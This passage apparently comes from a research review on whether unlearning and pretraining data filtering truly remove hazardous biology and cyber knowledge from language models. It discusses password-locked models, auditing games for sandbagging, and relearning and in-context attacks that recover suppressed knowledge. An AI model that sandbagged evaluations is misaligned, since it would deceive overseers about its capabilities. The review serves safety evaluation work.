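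The percentages are rough. All but one of those in the paper's table are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so 56% against 31% would be nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

Jain and colleagues used learning rates ten or a hundred times lower than in the original training, and the higher of the two sometimes changed the underlying computation. In the counting experiment, they trained the model only towards a new skill, never against its old one. Later work supports the idea of a wrapper in larger models. Shone and Dunlap brought back suppressed answers by restoring a few dozen neurons, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that disabling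 certain attention heads, the parts that move information between words, helped recover performance that models were withholding. But the birthdays that stayed forgotten in Deeb and Roger's experiment don't fit the wrapper idea well.

### Models locked with a password

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the original training established the skill, but nothing guaranteed that it survived the fine-tuning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models in which anyone with the password can check whether the skill is still there. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contains the password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. Researchers can then try to recover the skill without the password, and use the password to see exactly how much they missed.

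Fine-tuning on a few correct solutions, often just one, recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

Some of the training examples came from a mediocre model. After training on them, the locked model outperformed the model that wrote them. Those examples could hardly have taught it to outperform their source, so at least part of the improvement probably came from skill the locked model already had.

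However, these mediocre examples often left the locked model performing well below its level with the password. Even good examples never restored its full performance at explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing any, worked only if the locked model already got enough answers right to be rewarded. False negatives are therefore most likely when an evaluator has no good examples and the model almost never succeeds by chance. This could happen when the evaluator is looking for a skill that exceeds any available expert's.

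Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether locks are easy to undo only because fine-tuning adds them late. They trained tiny models to apply simple functions to numbers, and built the lock into some of them from the start. Those models took two to four times as many examples to unlock as the fine-tuned ones. This qualifies Jain and colleagues' result, since how easily a capability can be revived seems to depend partly on how it was hidden. Still, the number of examples was small, and all the models were eventually unlocked.

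### An auditing game

Researchers can use password-locked models to measure how often a test misses a hidden skill, but they also need models that hide nothing to measure how often it raises a false alarm. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. "Sandbagging" means that a model performs below its real ability in an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and a second team of auditors had to identify which were which. The auditors started with questions, prompts and probes, and were later allowed to retrain the models too.

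| Model | True state | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging | Confidence once they could retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Hides nothing, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Hides nothing, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Hides nothing, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

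At first the auditors were right about one model in five, and they declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. The percentages may be exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident verdicts, but the ranking is poor even if they are.

The auditors' most interesting mistake was about Yew, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing. They had the original model, under its own name, as a trusted reference. But Yew looked bigger, so they expected more from it, found its errors suspicious, and mistook a missing ability for a hidden one. People may make the same mistake when an unlearned model fails questions about virology, because its high MMLU score leads them to expect more from it.

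Cedar had learned to imitate an actual weaker model, so its errors looked natural. Changing the prompt improved Cedar's performance less than Yew's. Probes trained to detect deception gave high readings on Cedar, but on Oak the readings were no higher when it was underperforming than when the password was present. Double negatives also raised the probes' readings, which made Baobab look deceptive.

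Retraining worked much better. The auditors fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer from a stronger model and measured how much its score rose. This exposed Cedar. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, but a later analysis found it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points.

The password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain came from something other than removing the lock. Models that were hiding nothing also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted reference gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and the example contained the winning moves. A rise after retraining is therefore ambiguous even when the retraining uses only one example, and its size can greatly overstate how much a model was hiding.

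Taylor and colleagues found no false negatives with this method, but only two models in the final game were hiding capabilities, and both were made from the same Llama model. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons.

Under the game's rules, the models that hid nothing could score at most five points below the originals they came from, because the researchers could not reliably verify that a model had lost an ability. The game therefore included no model that had lost a skill through training, which is what successful unlearning would produce.

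### When a test finds nothing

In *Exploration Hacking*, researchers trained a model to withhold a skill, and its unrelated skills stayed intact. Reinforcement learning often failed to bring the skill back, but another kind of training quickly restored it. The failures were therefore false negatives that depended on the choice of training method.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reliably recovered performance by combining examples from weaker models with reinforcement learning. Neither was reliable alone, and the combination worked only if the model couldn't distinguish training from ordinary use. A model that could might do well during training and still underperform afterwards. Ordinary unlearning methods, such as RMU and gradient difference, don't train a model to behave differently in the two settings, so this problem is probably more serious for models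 built to underperform than for unlearned ones.

Neuropsychologists treat a score well below chance as a sign that a patient is faking memory loss. Such a score can also reveal that a model is hiding a capability, without any retraining. On 100 four-choice questions, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and fewer than 16 only about 1% of the time.

But a model can underperform without scoring that low. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models instructed to do badly tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always chooses C will score 25%, the same as random guessing would be expected to score. A score near 25% on WMDP is therefore compatible with either a lack of knowledge or deliberate underperformance.

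### Classifiers that never saw the images

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) compared models put through real unlearning methods with models that certainly lacked the information. They used image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch without the images to be forgotten. In the main experiment, the training data had 50,000 pictures in ten classes, and the classifiers had to forget 500 of the airplanes. The researchers chose unusual-looking airplanes because a classifier will recognise a typical one whether or not it was trained on that picture.

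They then trained every classifier a little more, using only the pictures it was supposed to remember. The classifier that had never seen the 500 airplanes recognised a little under half of them before this training, and that share hardly changed. Several unlearned classifiers started at about the same level but rose to nearly 100%. One of the methods that failed this way was Circuit Breakers, which, like RMU, pushes activations away from their original values. Since the extra training did almost nothing for the classifier that had never seen the airplanes, the unlearned ones must have kept traces of the forgotten pictures in their weights.

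Another test in the experiment gave a false negative. A membership inference attack predicts whether a picture was in the training data, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The attack was 52.2% accurate on the reference classifier and 51.6% accurate on one unlearned with SCRUB, a method that pushes the outputs for forgotten pictures away from the original outputs. SCRUB therefore passed this test, but further training brought back nearly all of what it had suppressed.

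A test on larger photographs was less clear. The reference classifier recognised 67.5% of the forgotten pictures before the extra training and 63.5% after it, while the SCRUB classifier went from 85.7% to 93.4%. The two differed in the direction we would expect, but SCRUB hadn't matched the reference even before the extra training.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could partly predict recovery from how far unlearning had moved the weights. They measured this as

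d = √Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ′)²

where θᵢ is a weight in the original classifier and θᵢ′ is the same weight after unlearning. Methods that made only small changes were easy to reverse, and those that moved the weights further generally resisted better. Blending the two sets of weights showed a similar pattern. Halfway between the original classifier and the one trained from scratch, accuracy collapsed, but halfway between the original and the SCRUB classifier it didn't. Distance was the better predictor of the two.

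Distance is still only a rough guide to what a network has lost. On a larger network, one of the methods designed to increase distance became easy to reverse when the researchers kept its old settings. More generally, swapping two neurons in a layer and all their connections doesn't change a network's behaviour. Enough swaps can move the weights a long way without removing anything, and the network would recover just as easily as before. A large distance produced by unlearning is still useful evidence, because unlearning doesn't normally shuffle neurons like this.

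### How closely these models resemble unlearned ones

Half of the training examples in password-locking ask for strong performance, which maintains the hidden skill. Unlearning does nothing to maintain the targeted knowledge and may damage some of it while blocking the rest. An unlearned model might therefore recover more slowly or less completely than a locked one, even if much of the knowledge is still there. The lock itself is a better match for methods like RMU, which disturb the model depending on the subject of the text, much as a lock depends on the password.

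The image classifiers are the closest match in that they went through actual unlearning, but forgetting 500 odd pictures of airplanes is a much narrower task than forgetting virology. The classifiers are good evidence that common unlearning methods can leave information behind, but weaker evidence about the side effects of removing a whole subject from a language model.

In the auditing game, whether a model's general skills were intact did not reveal whether it was hiding something. Oak withheld one skill and kept the rest, while Cedar, which was also hiding something, did badly on many tasks. Baobab and Maple hid nothing and performed well, and Yew performed poorly only because it was a small model. The team that built the models chose these combinations, so they show what is possible but not how often each occurs.

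The classifiers allow a better comparison. On the larger photographs, the classifier that was never trained on the forgotten pictures got 87.3% of ordinary test pictures right, and the SCRUB classifier got 85.8%. Leaving those pictures out of training did not lower general accuracy here, so a good test score was not evidence of hidden information.

Among classifiers that went through unlearning, though, the ones that best resisted recovery had the lowest test accuracy, so high accuracy did suggest that the forgotten pictures could be recovered. With one method, which keeps training on the retained pictures while shrinking the weights, this trade-off appears as unlearning continues.

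| Passes through the retained pictures | Test accuracy | Forgotten pictures recognised | Test accuracy after retraining | Forgotten pictures recognised after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91.7% | 77.8% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 60.0% | 93.1% | 82.2% |
| 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 92.8% | 66.1% |

Before retraining, the most thoroughly unlearned classifier scored 3.5 points lower on ordinary pictures than the least thoroughly unlearned one. A short retraining on the retained pictures cut that gap to 0.4 points, but the two still differed by more than 27 points on the forgotten pictures. Retraining therefore recovered most of the general skill lost to this method without bringing back all of the forgotten material. Afterward, it was hard to tell from accuracy on ordinary pictures which classifier had kept more of that material.

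## Removing knowledge without losing general skills

An image classifier can work well without a few hundred pictures of airplanes, but a language model might need knowledge of dangerous biology to be good at medicine or science in general. If it did, intact general skills would be a sign that the knowledge was still there. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models on data with very little dangerous biology in it.

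### Language models that never read the biology

The models have 6.9 billion weights, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and question-and-answer material. One model trained on the unfiltered data, and the others trained on the same number of tokens after a filter had removed documents related to hazardous biology.

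The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which O'Brien and colleagues had a language model pick out from biology papers in WMDP's forget set. More than 90% of documents aren't flagged and skip the second stage. In that stage, a small trained classifier checks the flagged documents and lets through the ones it rates as harmless.

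The "strong" filter skips the classifier and drops every document the keyword stage flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. The "weak" filter works the same way in the main part but adds the classifier in the final part, where it dropped 4.96%. Both discard a lot of harmless text. In one test, the keyword stage caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

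| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both parts | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Classifier in the main part only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

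Both biology tests use WMDP questions. The first leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. In the second, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers compare the probability it gives to the text of each answer.

On the second test, all four filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. None lost more than two points on MMLU, and three had a higher average on general tests than the unfiltered model. Most of that gain came from a single reading test, so filtering probably didn't make the models better. But these results are good evidence that a language model can lack a lot of hazardous biology knowledge without being worse in general.

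O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models failed only because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on hazardous biology, so the gap remained.

These experiments also provide something close to the reference model that WMDP lacked. The strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, well above the 25% expected by chance. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. Li and colleagues' unlearned Zephyr-7B scored only 29.3% on WMDP biology. The two models differ, and the filter surely missed some relevant text, but a model that simply lacked the knowledge would probably have scored higher than Zephyr. A WMDP score close to 25% may therefore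 be a sign of suppression.

### What happens to nearby biology

O'Brien and colleagues report no overall loss of skills outside biology. Ordinary biology is harder to judge from the table, because lower scores in one or two subjects would hardly change the MMLU average.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give clearer figures for how much removing one subject harms a related one. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 113 million to 1 billion weights, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting correct answers. In the largest model, the loss rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on other MMLU subjects. Across all four model sizes, the rise on biology questions was roughly a quarter to a third of the rise on medical ones. Their broad filter removed 20% of the training tokens, so a narrower one might do less damage.

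Shilov and colleagues similarly found that models trained without biology were worse at medicine and chemistry but not at history. Removing knowledge can damage closely related skills and still leave a broad average almost unchanged.

### Retraining the filtered models

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds up when someone changes the model's weights or activations. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by retraining their filtered models on WMDP's biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They also applied Circuit Breakers, a post-training safeguard, to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training against attacks on its activations. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the models with Circuit Breakers.

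Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but left the filtered models' hazardous biology scores unchanged. Wikipedia text can remove a block on knowledge a model already has, but it teaches very little advanced virology. We would expect this result if the filtered models had no hazardous knowledge to unblock.

Tests of the filtered models can also easily give false positives. When the researchers altered the activations to improve the models' answers, scores on multiple-choice questions rose surprisingly far, but scores on questions without visible options did not. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack worked through a general trick for multiple-choice tests. Training filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false also often raised the models' hazardous biology scores. False papers are a poor source of correct answers,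 so the rise probably came from better guessing.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But a filtered model can count as lacking the knowledge even if enough retraining would teach it. Under Google DeepMind's gold standard, a well-filtered model is the baseline for comparison.

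### Absent, or only hard to retrain

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the retraining results. Different sets of weights can often implement the same function, and they can respond differently to training. The researchers rewrote the weights of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model without changing its outputs. It then needed 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the biology questions it was training on, up from 125 before the rewrite. The filtered model needed 150. The rewrite had made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the filtered one without removing any knowledge, and a similar change made the filtered model faster.

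These runs lasted only 293 updates, so they don't reproduce the 10,000-step test. But they show that slow retraining alone can't prove that knowledge is absent.

A toy model in the same paper makes the reason clear. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at zero and is also its output. It trains once on a secret label Y, which is either +1 or −1, and then on n harmless examples with the label 0. Each step moves θ a fraction η of the way to the label, so at the end

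θ = η(1 − η)ⁿ Y

With η = 0.1 and n = 100, θ is about 0.0000027 or −0.0000027. The output is almost exactly zero, but the sign still reveals the secret with certainty. Retraining on Y would take practically as long as starting from a weight of exactly zero. So a model can keep all the information and still be as slow to retrain as one that never had it.

Glarou and Jaggi made a model much slower to retrain on medicine than one that had never learned it. They trained the model on filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents the filter had removed. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. A model trained only on filtered text needed 0.10 million, and applying RMU to that model raised this to only 0.15 million.

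The model with gradient ascent therefore took about 20 times as much retraining as the filtered one, even though its training had used medical text that the filtered model never saw. Making a right answer less likely can leave information about it in the weights, as Deeb and Roger's example of the World Health Organization shows. High resistance to retraining is valuable for safety, but it doesn't measure how little a model knows.

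Even the filtered model's 0.10 million tokens are hard to compare with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, because a model may get better at predicting medical papers mainly by learning their style, while WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. The best evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge is that their developers kept most of it out of the training data.

### Keeping knowledge in a removable part

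Filtering requires a separate training run for each combination of knowledge that a developer wants to keep or remove. The developer can instead train on all the data and direct the dangerous knowledge into parts of the network that they can later delete.

Shilov and colleagues developed one such method, selective gradient masking. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The training rule depends on the label of the text:

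- On biology articles, the whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved parts. It does this by setting the gradients for all the other weights to zero.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, training switches the reserved parts off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, the whole network trains normally, because some of them may contain biology that the labels missed.

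After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues applied this to a model with 254 million weights, then retrained it on a mixture of biology and other text. It took 350 steps to predict biology as well as a normally trained model. A model trained without biology articles took 325 steps, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles took 350. A model treated with RMU took only 50.

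The method slightly weakened the model's general skills, by as much as losing about 5% of the training compute would. That loss accounts for some of the resistance. When the researchers compared the model with filtered models stopped early to match its general skills, the difference in retraining disappeared in the later stages.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. One test used children's stories and aimed to remove Spanish while keeping English, but 20% of the Spanish text had no label. The final model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, yet its Spanish was only as good as that of a model trained normally on 965,000. Once the reserved parts had specialised in Spanish, they seem to have absorbed most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish too. The largest model in this test had only 64 million weights.

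Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to every layer for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for specialised code. The output of an expanded layer is

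h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the core, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only with some probability (50% in the main experiment). On general text, training always updates the core. In a fifth of these batches, it also turns on and updates one random module, so the core learns to work with or without a module. Removing virology means setting its mᵢ to 0.

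In GRAM's main experiment, the general weights also learned from about half of the batches of dual-use text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which they are frozen for all of them. Switching off the virology module therefore doesn't guarantee that the virology knowledge is gone, and the case for GRAM depends on how closely the model with the module off matches one trained on filtered data.

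Roland and colleagues measured this with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 on some kind of text means the model predicts that text as well as a normal model does after 80% of its training. They first tested GRAM on small models trained on children's stories, and used MaxEnt as the example of ordinary unlearning. MaxEnt trains a finished model to give every possible next token a similar probability when it reads the forget set.

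| Method | Other topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even a filtered model predicts the missing topics fairly well, because children's stories share much of their language. After retraining, the MaxEnt model had regained almost all of its lost performance on those topics, while the GRAM model stayed close to the filtered one. The filtered and MaxEnt models had the same score on other topics, so a developer who looked only at that score could not have told which model had never been trained on the missing topics and which still had suppressed knowledge of them.

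The pattern was similar with 800-million-weight models and the four realistic domains. GRAM roughly matched filtering before and after retraining, while retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's effect. When only half of the training text had labels, GRAM removed far more than filtering did, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed domains, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both methods, larger models fell further behind normal models on the removed domains but stayed close to them on general text. Larger models were also harder to retrain, but the retraining set stayed at about half a million tokens per domain while the original training data grew about a hundredfold, so the retraining attack became relatively weaker. The team ran each method only once at the two largest sizes.

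### Removing knowledge after training

All of these methods require control over the original training. A developer with a finished model needs to know whether knowledge can still be removed, and whether removing it would damage other skills.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with an experiment on what a model's outputs can reveal. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same predictions.

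All three models now behaved almost identically in both English and Korean. But when the researchers retrained them on Korean, the model that used to be bilingual learned it much faster than the other two. Its weights still contained something useful that no longer appeared in its outputs. An experiment with arithmetic, where the forbidden skills were multiplication and division, gave the same result. No test of general skills could have told these models apart, because the training had matched their outputs.

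Distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs, may offer a way to remove knowledge. A developer can unlearn the dangerous material in the original model and then distil the result into a new one. The new model learns the behaviour without receiving the old weights, where the hidden knowledge would be. Lee and colleagues tried this after unlearning with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU, and distillation always made relearning slower. In some cases the new model was about as slow to learn the material as one trained on filtered data.

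Starting again from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets how much of it to add, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At the strongest settings in the small-scale tests, UNDO resisted relearning as well as perfect filtering did and used 60–80% as much compute.

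The loss of general skills was easier to see in a real pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, which made the hazardous knowledge in WMDP harder to relearn but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general skills. The researchers think the main cause of the loss was too little repair, because they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. If they are right, general skills declined more because distillation was limited than because those skills depended on hazardous knowledge.

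### Changing only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to prevent the damage. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris. Training can make the answer "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but also by weakening the general concept of a capital city. Sondej and Yang calculated that an ordinary unlearning update for Paris would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as the Paris fact.

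They think retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others because the original unlearning mostly damaged ideas that the facts share, and retraining repairs those ideas.

CIR removes the shared part from each update before applying it. An update to a layer combines the activations coming into the layer with the gradients coming back from later layers. CIR finds the directions in which these vary most across the training text, on the assumption that common directions represent general ideas. If a is a list of activations with its average direction already taken out, and p₁ to p_k are the most common remaining directions, CIR uses

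a_pure = a − Σᵢ (a · pᵢ) pᵢ

It does the same to the gradients. The researchers removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and stopped unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, the older methods lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise in loss. They then retrained each model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, as Deeb and Roger had done.

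After retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, partly because Circuit Breakers had barely lowered it at all. Even without a retain set, CIR held accuracy after retraining to 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity, and the full method did better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, models trained with both CIR and MLP Breaking, the loss that Sondej and Yang use, also kept their general skills and recovered relatively little.

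Sondej and Yang also noticed that unlearning tended to last if it happened before the general loss had risen by 0.1%, while later unlearning was usually easy to reverse. Allowing ten times as much general damage barely improved CIR's results. For updates like these, intact general skills are a mildly encouraging sign that the unlearning will last, because damage to them suggests the unlearning has disrupted shared ideas that retraining can repair.

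It is less certain that CIR removes the facts. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss facts that were hidden separately. This is more likely with CIR than with RMU, because CIR is designed to make its changes as specific to each fact as possible. The test was also small. If each run used a fifth of the biology questions, it relied on only about 22.

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) show in *CRISP* that a selective method can largely preserve nearby skills. CRISP identifies activation patterns that are much more common in dangerous text than in ordinary biology, and trains the model to suppress them. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut accuracy in hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy in high-school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered accuracy in high-school and college biology to 67.8%.

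Filtering damages nearby biology, so CRISP's small loss there could mean that the knowledge is only hidden. The loss could also be small because CRISP trains on ordinary biology to preserve it. These scores were measured before any retraining, so they are compatible with either hiding or removal.

### Larger models, real skills and tangled subjects

All of these models are small by current standards. The unfiltered Deep Ignorance model got only 45% on MMLU, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion weights in which filtering reduced performance on the target subject more as the models grew, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to 5 billion. A much more capable model might still work out missing facts from general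 science, which would weaken the effect of filtering.

However, Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text. A large model could be bad at predicting virology papers and still reason its way to an answer that matters. WMDP has a similar limitation, because it tests separate facts rather than whether someone could carry out a plan. A model can also use facts in the prompt that it didn't learn in training.

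Entanglement is a more serious objection because it applies however good the tests are. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in only a small share of documents. They contrast this with toxic language, where earlier filtering experiments gave mixed results. But even precise knowledge can be mixed in with useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard too much.

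Cybersecurity knowledge is hard to remove without losing general skills. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers about security, networks and operating systems, while the core was trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Removing the module takes away much of the academic knowledge, but finding a flaw in a program also depends on understanding programs. A developer can't remove all of that understanding and keep a good programming assistant. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

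### How likely intact skills are after removal

For filtering, P(intact | removed) appears to be high for broad general skills. General performance held up in all 15 cases, which include four filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues, four model sizes from Glarou and Jaggi, and seven from Roland and colleagues. If the true rate were 82%, that would happen only about once in 20 tries. The cases aren't fully independent and the tests differ, but the rate is probably far above the 30% in the earlier invented example. With P(intact | hidden) at 90%, as in that example, a rate between 82% and 100% gives a likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 0.9, so a steady general score would hardly change the odds that the capability is hidden rather than removed.

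The probability is lower for skills close to the target, because filtering measurably damaged them. It is also lower for subjects like hacking, where the dangerous skill is largely made up of useful ones.

Selective gradient masking and GRAM should be nearly as likely as filtering to preserve broad skills, though slightly less so because of their overhead. The evidence that they remove knowledge is also slightly weaker, since the shared weights can learn some of it. With distillation, the probability of preserving broad skills depends on how much repair training the developer does. It was high in the small experiments, where Lee and colleagues generally kept training until the model had regained 95% of its other skills, but distillation with little repair training can fail, as it did with the Gemma model.

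CIR stops before it does much general damage, so general skills will stay intact whether or not it has removed any knowledge. How much knowledge it can remove within that limit remains unknown. Sondej and Yang targeted a few hundred facts and expect that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would take orders of magnitude more.

Too few removals have been confirmed so far to estimate the probability for RMU and gradient difference when they are applied to knowledge from the original training. The closest case is the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study. Gradient difference seems to have removed them with little general damage, but the model had learned them only through fine-tuning.

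## What hazard intact skills leave

An unlearned model may still have dangerous knowledge in its weights, and it may still be able to help someone do harm. These are separate claims, because a model can be useful to an attacker even when the dangerous knowledge is gone, but people often treat them as one.

The usual word for such help is uplift. Roughly, it is the difference that the model makes to a person's chances:

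uplift = P(success | other sources and the model) − P(success | other sources alone)

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses such a threshold from OpenAI's safety rules. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards making known biological threats.

A model can have a banned fact in its weights and still provide no uplift, because anyone could look the fact up. It can also lack the fact but help a lot once the user supplies it, by explaining it or finding the mistake in the user's plan. That kind of help depends on general skills, so a steady MMLU score is weak evidence about what the weights contain, but better evidence that the model could use dangerous information if someone provided it.

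### An open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models, which had read very little hazardous biology. They had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Each question had to be one that experts could answer from memory and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then gave the models the questions "closed-book", without the abstract, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

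The filtered model did little better than guessing on the closed-book test, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test, where it was given an abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may be because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with what it already knew. Google DeepMind's cost standard uses a well-filtered model as its baseline, yet this one still gave the right answers once it had the abstract.

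This is unsurprising because the questions were trivial for anyone with the abstract, so they mostly tested reading, which the filter hadn't impaired. The experiment also put the right abstract in the prompt every time, which a real search wouldn't always do. The result is therefore good evidence that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text, but much weaker evidence that a model of this size could turn a virology paper into useful advice.

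When the researchers applied Circuit Breakers to the filtered models, the models mostly failed the open-book questions even though the answers were in the prompt. Circuit Breakers disrupt the models' activations, so it makes little difference whether the information comes from the weights or from the user. But after fine-tuning, none of the models, even those with both filtering and Circuit Breakers, resisted the open-book test.

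Closed-book scores don't show how much a model can help someone who supplies the missing information. EleutherAI's release page, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists scores for the unfiltered model with Circuit Breakers and extra training against attacks on its activations. That model gets 24.4% on the hazardous questions without visible options and 42.7% on MMLU, and the strongly filtered model scores almost the same. But the filtered model is probably more helpful to someone who can only send prompts and has a relevant paper to paste in, because it has no safeguard to stop it from using the paper.

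Adding Circuit Breakers to the strongly filtered model lowered its MMLU score from 43.2% to 39.5%. With both Circuit Breakers and the extra training, it scored 42.1%, and its average on four general tests was slightly higher than before. So, at least on these tests, blocking the use of dangerous text doesn't have to make a model much worse at everything else.

### Teaching the model again in the prompt

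Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that this problem affects even perfect unlearning. Language models can learn from their prompts, an ability called in-context learning. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ the forbidden material, an attacker looks for a prompt such that

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With the right prompt, the unlearned model behaves like the original model without that prompt. The prompt does not change the weights, so a test of the weights would not detect a problem.

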